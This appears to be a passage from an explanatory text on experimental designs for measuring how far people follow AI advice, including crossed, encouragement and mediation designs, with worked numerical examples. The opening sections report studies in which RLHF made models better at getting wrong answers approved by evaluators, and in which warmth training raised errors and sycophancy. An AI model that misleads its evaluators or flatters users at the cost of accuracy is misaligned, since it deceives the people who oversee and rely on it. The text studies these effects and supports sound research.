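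The reading task is effectively a one-step advice experiment in which the approval rate measures how often people follow the advice. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward model, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

The evaluators' errors reveal more than the approval figures do. An evaluator is mistaken on approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. If the model's own accuracy did not change at all, the changes in approval and in errors together determine which outputs gained approval. The last two columns are calculated in this way, as shares of all outputs:

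| Task and reward model | Approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of this task | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

Almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs, so the evaluators became less selective. In the first row, the share of their decisions that were right fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, worse than chance. A pure rise in compliance strength would have increased approval of right outputs as well as wrong ones. A treatment like this therefore can't replace one that only makes people follow an AI more often.

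Wen and colleagues compared how often people accepted wrong answers from the two versions. The versions might be wrong on different questions, and one version's mistakes might be harder to spot, so they compared acceptance only on questions that both had got wrong. On those questions, acceptance in the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model, and in programming it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

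Selecting the questions that both versions of a model get wrong doesn't cause post-treatment bias, because a researcher can run both versions on every question and the selected set is the same for both. Selecting cases by a result of the treatment usually does cause this bias, because nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved in both groups of an experiment. In the reading task there were only two possible answers, so two wrong versions must have given the same one, and only their arguments differed. The programming comparison is looser, since two programs that both fail may fail in different ways.

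The result may not hold for large modern models or for evaluators with more time. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, though it is not a replication. After RLHF, a model's replies got top marks from evaluators much more often, and in a marketplace-based test they also contained more empty, evasive or unverified statements.

### A warmer tone and more errors

Training for style alone can also change the answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound friendlier, from a small Llama to GPT-4o. For training data, they rewrote the chatbot's messages in real conversations with people to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of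 1,617 conversations.

The researchers then tested each model before and after the training on four sets of questions:

| Questions about | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

After allowing for differences between tasks and models, the average rise was 7.4 points. It reached 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

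Standard capability tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and a mathematics test, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A researcher who ran only these tests would have concluded that the training had changed the models' tone but not their capability.

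Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a 7.0-point rise in errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors then rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, but by less and not consistently. This matters for experimenters who plan to change an adviser's tone with a prompt.

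The study had no human decision-makers, so it can't show whether people would follow a warm model more.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Even a small loss of accuracy from persuasion training can reverse an experiment's conclusion. In the earlier example, doctors who were right 70% of the time alone went from using an 80%-accurate AI's answers in 40% of cases to using them in 60%, which should have raised team accuracy from 74% to 76%. If persuasion training caused the same rise but also lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, team accuracy would be 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 70% = 73%, and the researcher might conclude that following the AI more often does harm.

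Researchers can look for a leak before the experiment by testing both versions on the kind of question and in the style of conversation that participants will use. The warmth results show why a general benchmark isn't enough. The test also has to be large. If two models are each right about 80% of the time and each answers a different set of 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, as big as the leak in the example. Giving both versions the same 500 questions shrinks the margin to about 2.8 points if one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions.

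Researchers can state in advance the largest difference they would accept and test whether the data rule out anything larger, rather than rely on finding no significant difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for their AI label, showing that any effect on persuasion was smaller than 3.7 points. The same kind of test would suit a claim that training left accuracy unchanged.

A model can pass these tests and still give different advice in the experiment, because participants ask different things. Researchers therefore also need to score the actual conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the length of the chatbot's messages, the number of claims and their accuracy across groups, although every group had the same chatbot. Accuracy ranged only from 95.2% to 96.3%. But people who had seen the chatbot's instructions wrote more messages, so they received more replies and more claims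 in total.

The comparison of people's decisions can then use matched questions, as Wen and colleagues' did. Imagine 100 two-choice questions, with the original model right on 80 and the persuasive one on 75:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 73 |
| Only the original right | 7 |
| Only the persuasive version right | 2 |
| Both versions wrong | 18 |

The two versions recommend the same answer on 91 questions, and that answer is right on 73 of them (80%) and wrong on 18. If people switch to the persuasive version's answer more often on these 91 questions, its arguments or manner must be responsible, since the answers are identical. Comparing the versions separately on the 73 and the 18 also shows whether people follow the persuasive version more when it is right and when it is wrong. On the remaining nine questions the versions recommend different answers, so a comparison there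 mixes the effect of the answer with the effect of how it is presented.

In live conversation, a model may give different participants different answers to the same question. Researchers should therefore choose the matched questions beforehand, by running each version several times without participants. If they instead selected afterwards, keeping only the conversations in which the model gave the expected answer, they would bring back post-treatment bias, because a participant who argues well can talk a model out of its answer. They could still report how often each version changed its answer during the experiment. If the persuasive version did so less often, some of its success would come from holding its position, and participants would have had less chance of hearing the right answer on questions it got wrong.

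## Estimating the two effects with crossed and encouragement designs

A *crossed design* separately randomises the AI's capability and a treatment meant to change how strongly people follow its advice, so researchers observe every combination of the two. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that was not crossed. Georgia State University randomly gave 520 of 1,037 students a package of support that included computer alerts about students at risk, regular reviews of their degree plans, and specially trained advisers. The package raised the graduation rate by 7%, but the trial did not show how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the advisers. A crossed trial would also have included a group with alerts and ordinary advisers and a group with trained advisers but no alerts.

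### Running a crossed experiment

The researcher saves two sets of AI answers to the same cases, for example one that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time. Half of the participants get one set and half get the other. Within each half, the researcher encourages a randomly chosen group to follow the advice, for example with a message or a charge for overriding it. This creates four groups, and each person stays in the same group throughout.

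The researcher then runs *manipulation checks* to find out whether each treatment changed only what it was meant to change:

- The saved answers should be the same with and without the push.
- When people disagree with the AI, those who got the push should switch to its answer more often.
- The push should make people switch more often to both right and wrong advice, rather than making them more selective.
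- People's first answers should be equally accurate in all four groups.

If the four groups scored as in the earlier worked example (65%, 67%, 70% and 74%), better advice would raise scores by an average of 6 points and stronger following by an average of 3, with an interaction of 2 points.

The interaction is much harder to detect than the two average effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting each at the 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 1,900 decisions in total for the effect of capability, 7,400 for the effect of following and 67,000 for the interaction. It would need more decisions if each person made many of them, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

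### Why the same push can have unequal effects

Randomising the push independently of capability does not mean that people will follow both AIs equally often. They may already follow the better AI more, and the push may also work better with it. Suppose that people are right 60% of the time alone and that the results are:

| | Without the push | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 70% of the time | Followed with probability 0.50; team right 65% | Followed with probability 0.60; team right 66% |
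| AI right 80% of the time | Followed with probability 0.60; team right 72% | Followed with probability 0.80; team right 76% |

The push adds 1 point of accuracy with the weaker AI and 4 points with the better one. The gain is larger with the better AI partly because following it improves accuracy more, and partly because the push raised following by 20 points with the better AI but only 10 with the weaker one. Without the push, the better AI's team is 7 points more accurate, but the gap would be only 5 points if people followed both AIs with probability 0.50.

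*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) gives a similar example from another field. It takes data from an experiment on how news stories about immigration affected readers' anxiety and opinions, and adds a separate, simulated push to change anxiety. In the simulated population, the push would work on 73% of people who had read a negative story with a picture of a Latino man, but on only 39% of the others.

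A researcher could push people harder to follow the weaker AI until they followed both AIs equally often, but the different pushes might have different side effects. A computer could instead impose the AI's answer on the same share of cases in both groups, but that wouldn't show what people would do if they chose when to follow. The remaining option is to let following vary and estimate how much each extra followed recommendation is worth.

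### Estimating the value of following

An *encouragement design* randomises a push towards following the advice but leaves people free to ignore it. Researchers can then sort decisions into what economists call *always-takers* (the person would follow the AI with or without the push), *never-takers* (the person would not follow it either way) and *compliers* (the person would follow it only if pushed). The same person may be an always-taker on one case and a never-taker on another.

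Suppose that an AI is right 70% of the time and people alone are right 60% of the time. The push raises the probability of following from 0.50 to 0.70, and team accuracy rises from 65% to 67%. If the push never makes anyone follow less, people would always follow in 50% of decisions, never follow in 30%, and follow only if pushed in the other 20%. The push changes nothing in the first two groups, so the whole 2-point gain must come from the last one:

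value of an extra followed recommendation = rise in accuracy / rise in following = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10

Each extra followed recommendation therefore adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a right decision. The push is an *instrumental variable*, something that changes following at random and affects accuracy in no other way. The estimate requires three assumptions:

- **Random assignment:** the people who get the push are otherwise like those who do not.
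- **Exclusion:** the push affects accuracy only by changing whether people follow.
- **Monotonicity:** the push never makes anyone follow less.

The result depends on what the researcher counts as following. In the example, a person follows the AI when they use its answer, even if it is the same as their own. If the person and the AI make errors independently, they disagree on 46% of cases, so the push raises the share of final decisions that match the AI by only 9.2 points, from 77% to 86.2%. Dividing 2 by 9.2 gives a gain of about 22 points per changed decision. The estimate based on the example's definition is also correct, but it averages over all the cases in which the push led the person to use the AI's answer, including those where the two already agreed.

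Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, count changed decisions in a design that randomises whether people see the advice at all. A decision is *always aligned* if it would match the AI's recommendation whether or not the person saw it, and *never aligned* if it would match in neither case. It is *yielding* if it would match only if the person saw the recommendation, and *contrarian* if it would match only if they did not. If no decisions are contrarian, the ratio gives the average benefit of seeing the advice among yielding decisions.

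An encouragement design estimates the effect of following the AI only for decisions that the encouragement changed. People probably respond to encouragement mostly when they are unsure. If they would have been right on only 50% of those cases by themselves, and the AI is right on 70%, following it raises their accuracy on those cases by 20 percentage points. But the people who never follow the AI may be experts who would do worse if they did.

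A weak push also gives an imprecise estimate. With 5,000 independent decisions in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 2-point gain in accuracy is about 1.9 points, so the margin on the 10-point estimate is about 9 points. If the push had raised following by only 5 points, the margin would be about 37 points.

### When the push has side effects

Suppose the push also makes people look at the cases less carefully, so that their own accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. Team accuracy with the push is 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 58% = 66.4%, and the estimate falls to 0.014 / 0.20 = 7 points. This is too low, because the AI is 10 points more accurate than people who did not get the push and 12 points more accurate than people who did.

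A weak push makes this error larger, because the researcher divides the side effect by a smaller increase in following. If the push had the same side effect but raised following only from 0.50 to 0.55, team accuracy would fall from 65% to 64.6%. The estimate would be −8 points, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that following the AI lowers accuracy. Comparing the accuracy of first answers between the groups can reveal such a side effect.

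Monotonicity can also fail, for example if a message praising the AI makes some people suspicious. Suppose the message makes people start following in 25% of decisions, where the AI's answer adds 10 points of accuracy, and stop following in 5% of decisions, where it would have added 30. Team accuracy rises by 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 point and following by 20 points, so the estimate is 5 points, less than the true benefit in either group. Researchers cannot directly identify people who respond this way, because each person either gets the message or does not. A pilot study could show whether the message lowers following among some kinds of people, such as experts.

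### Treating the recommendation as the push

The recommendation itself can also serve as the instrument. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, which they revised in November 2026, consider a manager who decides whether to hire an applicant. An algorithm may recommend hiring, recommend not hiring, or make no recommendation. The manager has a *potential decision* for each possibility, although researchers observe only one of them. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight possible combinations, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four response types:

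| Response type | Algorithm recommends not hiring | No recommendation | Algorithm recommends hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Own decision | Own decision | Own decision |
| Comply | Does not hire | Own decision | Hires |
| Defy | Hires | Own decision | Does not hire |
| Change | Opposite of own decision | Own decision | Opposite of own decision |

They then assume monotonicity, which here means that a recommendation can move the manager only towards the recommended action. This rules out the "defy" and "change" types, which would make sense mainly if the algorithm were badly designed. The manager's behaviour on any case can then be described by the *active decision*, which is what the manager does without a recommendation, and by whether the manager complies. The final decision is the recommendation if there is one and the manager complies, and the active decision otherwise.

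The framework also assumes exclusion. McLaughlin and Spiess note that this assumption fails if the recommendation changes something that a yes-or-no decision does not record, such as the manager's effort or timing.

The result of using an algorithm can be split into two parts. The *triage effect* is the result if people carried out every recommendation and, where there was none, decided as they would without an algorithm. For an algorithm that always makes a recommendation, this is the algorithm's own accuracy. The *response effect* is the gain or loss from what people actually do instead, including overriding recommendations and deciding differently on cases without one.

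### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the framework with 1,083 online participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on their role, which only the participant could see, and their personality type (A to E), which only the algorithm could see. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who knew only the role, or only the personality type, could get 76% of decisions right.

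Participants saw how role and personality type related to quality, and which types their algorithm recommended. They could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was right, but did not learn whether their decisions were correct as they went along. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four algorithms or none:

- **Predictive** made the most accurate recommendations possible from personality type alone. It recommended rejecting type A and hiring everyone else.
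- **Complementary** assumed that people would hire the engineers anyway, so it made the best recommendations for the other applicants. It recommended rejecting types A and E.
- **Triage** was like Predictive but made no recommendation for types B and C.
- **Complementary Triage** was like Complementary but made no recommendation for types B and C.

In the table, the triage effects follow from the share of good applicants of each type and the decisions of people without an algorithm:

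| Algorithm | Triage effect | Right decisions in the experiment | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.0% | 76.2% | +0.2 points |
| Complementary | 72.0% | 81.6% | +9.6 points |
| Triage | 74.6% | 78.8% | +4.2 points |
| Complementary Triage | 70.6% | 80.1% | +9.5 points |

The Complementary algorithm was 4 points less accurate than the Predictive one by itself, but people who used it were 5.4 points more accurate. They overrode it more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%. Many of these overrides were correct because participants knew that every engineer was good. The Complementary algorithm gave up accuracy on the engineers, where people did not need help, and gained it on applicants they were unsure about. The small difference between Complementary and Complementary Triage could be due to chance.

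Participants knew far more about their algorithm than most real users do, but many still misunderstood it. Of the 961 participants with an algorithm, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly, which McLaughlin and Spiess take as evidence that people need to understand an algorithm to work well with it. But participants answered these questions after they were assigned their algorithms, and some algorithms may be easier to understand than others, so comparing only the people who passed could introduce post-treatment bias.

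### Why compliance may not carry over to a better model

The same recommendation can mean different things when it comes from different algorithms. The Predictive algorithm recommended rejecting only type A, and 40% of those applicants were good. The Complementary algorithm recommended rejecting types A and E, and half of those were good. A recommendation to hire was right 80% of the time from the first algorithm and 87% of the time from the second, so a sensible participant would respond to the two differently.

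McLaughlin and Spiess therefore let both compliance and active decisions depend on the algorithm's whole pattern of recommendations. They add that responses may also depend on the interface, how the algorithm is explained, and the person's experience with it. A factory that measures how often inspectors follow a 70%-accurate aid can't assume they will follow a 90%-accurate one equally often, or on the same kinds of cases, so it would have to measure again with the new aid.

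Some models assume, more simply, that compliance stays fixed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study people who make a series of decisions, such as doctors treating a patient over time. In their main model, the person follows the algorithm with a fixed probability and otherwise does what they did before, as in the simple formula for team accuracy. They show that even rare departures from an algorithm's plan can produce much worse results than either the plan or the old practice, because each decision affects the situation the person faces next. The model helps in choosing advice that still works when people follow only part of it. But because it treats compliance as fixed, it can't predict how a change in the advice would affect compliance.

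The hiring data can be used to test whether people respond to a recommendation the same way across algorithms. If they do, a designer can combine the algorithms by choosing, for each personality type, the recommendation given to the group that made the most accurate decisions about that type. The combined algorithm should then do at least as well as any of the originals. When McLaughlin and Spiess did this, the result was the Triage algorithm, which had already scored 2.8 points lower than the Complementary one. Chance differences between groups may have led them to pick the wrong recommendation for some types, but the result suggests that people's responses depended on the algorithm as a whole.

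### How much of a better AI's effect comes through following

A new AI can improve decisions directly, because its answers are better, and indirectly, because people follow it more. How much people follow the AI is a *mediator*, a factor through which the treatment affects the outcome. In the worked example, the indirect effect is 4 or 2 of the 9 points gained, depending on which change we count first.

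Researchers often try to estimate the indirect effect by randomising only the treatment and measuring the mediator. Acharya and colleagues warn that this approach relies on non-randomised data, because people choose how much to follow the advice. Imai and colleagues prove that, when the mediator and outcome are both binary, researchers cannot determine even the sign of the indirect effect from such data without further assumptions.

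Their *parallel design* adds a second experiment by randomly splitting participants into two halves. In the first half, the researcher randomises which AI people get and lets them decide when to follow it. In the second, the researcher randomises both the AI and whether each final decision uses its answer, which is a crossed design with imposed following. The design assumes that a decision turns out the same whether the participant or the researcher chose to follow the AI. That seems reasonable for a single yes-or-no answer, as long as people work equally hard in both halves.

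Even so, the two experiments give an exact indirect effect only if following makes the same difference with both AIs on every case. This assumption is almost certainly false when the AIs differ in capability. If the new AI is right on a case and the old one is wrong, someone who would have been wrong alone benefits from following the new AI but not the old one. Without the assumption, the parallel design gives only a range of possible values, which may not show whether the indirect effect is positive.

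Saved answers can fill in much of what is missing. If researchers have both AIs' answers and the person's first answer on every case, they can calculate what would have happened if the person had followed the old AI on exactly the cases where the person followed the new one. The calculation fails only where the new AI agreed with the person and the old one did not, because those cases don't show whether the person would have followed an AI that disagreed.

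In the *crossover design*, each person first chooses freely whether to follow one AI, and the researcher then gives them the other AI and imposes the same choice. The design assumes that the first round doesn't affect the second, but someone who has just seen an X-ray with one AI's advice will probably remember it. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls this a strong assumption and suggests interviewing people again weeks later, although that costs more. Imai and colleagues mention a survey on immigration, with two weeks between rounds, in which there was little sign that the first round affected the second.

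If researchers can't set the mediator directly, they can randomise a push to change it, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) also recommends. In Imai and colleagues' *parallel encouragement design*, people in the second experiment may be pushed to follow the adviser more, pushed to follow it less, or not pushed. A gentle push is less likely than an imposed decision to have side effects, but it gives only a range for the indirect effect, and the most precise conclusions apply only to people who respond to the push. A push can also backfire. Imai and colleagues discuss making people more anxious by asking them to write about a frightening experience, but note that writing about an emotion can relieve it.

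### When behaviour changes with repeated use

People may follow an AI differently after they have used it for a while, even if the AI stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined such changes or any lasting effects after the assistance ended. They define four effects, all of which compare people at the same point in a trial. Suppose that in the tenth week doctors make the following share of right decisions:

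| Doctors' experience with the AI | Right in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time this week | 74% |
| Had it every week, including this one | 77% |
| Had it every week until this one | 68% |

The *immediate effect* of the AI is 4 points, the difference between the first two rows. The *habituation effect*, which comes from having used the AI before, adds another 3 points. The *global effect* is their sum, 7 points. The *skilling effect* is −2 points, meaning that doctors who lose the AI do worse than those who never had it. Comparing doctors in the same week keeps the researcher from mistaking changes in the patients, or doctors' growing general experience, for an effect of using the AI.

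Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge design* to measure all four effects. Some doctors always have the AI and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, while the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Each period after the first includes doctors in all four situations. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules, and so at least ten doctors.

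Many trials instead randomise each decision, so that the same doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not others. Fifty-two of the trials in the review did this. The method can give the wrong answer because doctors in such a trial use the AI less than they would in normal practice, and because what they learn from it can affect their unaided decisions. Wang and Baiocchi work out the error for three simple patterns of behaviour. In this example, the AI is right 80% of the time, doctors see its advice for half of their patients, and the trial is long. Seeing the advice at first raises the share of decisions that match it by 20 points, and the strength of the habit is 0.2 in their formulas:

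| How doctors change with use | True global effect | Estimate from randomising decisions |
|---|---|---|
| They follow all advice more | 24 points | 18 points |
| They follow less after seeing the AI make mistakes | 9.6 points | 10.8 points |
| They follow right advice more and wrong advice less | 32 points | 22 points |

In the first pattern, which Wang and Baiocchi call automation bias, people increasingly agree with the AI. This improves their decisions, because in the model the AI is 80% accurate and agreeing with it is always better on average than disagreeing.

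The value of each yielding decision helps distinguish these patterns. In the first two, it stays at 60 points because doctors change only how often they yield. In the third, it rises from 60 to 100 points because by the end doctors change their minds only when the AI is right. If the cases and the AI's accuracy stay the same, a change in this value over time suggests that people have become more or less selective about when they yield.

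The stepped design avoids the errors in the table, but its estimates vary more by chance because each comparison uses only some of the doctors. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of the first pattern, the stepped design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising decisions did when the habit was strong. It needed at least about 3,700 when the habit was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. With so few people, a researcher who wants only the global effect may do better to give each person the AI for every decision or for none.

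Repeated use also complicates crossed experiments. People who get feedback may gradually learn which AI is better, so two groups that follow equally often at first may later follow at different rates. A push on one case may also affect how the person treats the next, which is a good reason to randomise the push by person rather than by case. Researchers can plot following and accuracy by case order to see whether the effects change. Adding the stepped design to an experiment with two AIs and five periods would raise the number of schedules from ten to about twenty, and adding a push would double it again.

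Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI gives a single recommended action and does not change during the trial, so their estimates don't cover chatbots that adapt to each user. They also assume that one doctor's AI does not affect another doctor's decisions. If colleagues discuss the AI or compete for the same hospital beds, researchers may have to randomise whole departments or hospitals.
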